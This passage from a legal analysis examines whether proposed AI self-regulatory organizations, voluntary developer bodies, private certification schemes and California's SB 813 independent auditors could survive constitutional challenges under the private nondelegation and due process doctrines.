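Enforcement is harder because an appeal may come too late to undo the harm. If the SRO suspended a model made by Halden, the fictional developer, and Halden's customers moved to a rival during the appeal, winning months later would not bring them back. After *Alpine*, the safest design would have the agency review a suspension before it took effect, or issue the order itself when the danger was too urgent to wait. Thomas leaves suspensions of released models to the agency. But he would also make models pass the SRO's tests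 before anyone could use them, so a failed test would keep a model off the market without an agency order. Congress could fix this by giving the developer a quick appeal to the agency.

To satisfy the Fifth Circuit, the agency would also need some control over investigations. It could approve subpoenas and lawsuits in advance, as the FTC now does for horse racing, and keep the power to stop an investigation. Thomas thinks that letting only the SRO enforce the rules would raise nondelegation problems, which is one reason he wants the agency to be able to act against developers directly.

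An AI SRO could also face a challenge under *Carter Coal* because, with only five or six developers, each industry governor would be regulating direct competitors. An independent majority on the board reduces this risk, and the Horseracing Authority, which has one, survived a due process challenge. Thomas's plan to have the agency, rather than the SRO, write the rules for open-weight models would also help, because otherwise companies selling closed models could write rules for rivals that had no vote.

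The FRONTIER Act faces fewer of these problems, since a Commerce official would write the rules and only the Secretary could suspend a model.

### A voluntary body

A group of developers that agrees on safety rules and enforces them by contract isn't using federal power, so the doctrine mostly doesn't apply to it. The White House Accord therefore raises little concern under the doctrine. Thomas's interim plan for a voluntary body probably raises little concern either, because the government would base its purchases only on guidelines that its own officials had approved.

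Calling membership voluntary isn't enough, however. The law requires people in horse racing to register and agree to follow the Authority's rules before they take part in covered races, and the Fifth Circuit didn't treat that agreement as a defense. A court could take the same view if a developer couldn't sell a model without joining.

Under Dean Ball's plan, certification by a private body would protect a developer from some lawsuits. Developers would not have to join, but the private body would in effect decide whether an injured person could recover damages. If Congress adopted the plan, the victim could argue that the private body was exercising government power. The government's licensing of the private body would help to answer this argument, and a right to challenge the certificate before an agency would help more.

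### California's designated auditors

The federal separation of powers limits what Congress, the president and federal agencies can delegate, but it does not govern how California divides power under its own constitution. SB 813 would instead be subject to state law on delegation and to the federal guarantee of due process, which also binds states. In 1971 a California appeals court struck down a forestry law that let timber owners write the rules for logging.

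There are few grounds for a constitutional challenge to SB 813 as enacted, because an IVO makes no rules, can't punish anyone and audits only companies that choose to hire it. The 2025 bill was much more vulnerable to a challenge, because the state could not have changed the certifiers' rules and a certificate would have defeated most lawsuits by injured people.

The question would arise again if California made audits compulsory. The system that Newsom's advisers proposed in November would probably survive a constitutional challenge, since the state would set the baseline standards and keep the power to halt a model. His September order includes a riskier idea, which is to check developers' safety documents against standards that an IVO considers adequate. If the state then penalized a company for failing the check, a private auditor would have chosen the legal standard without any public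 official's approval.
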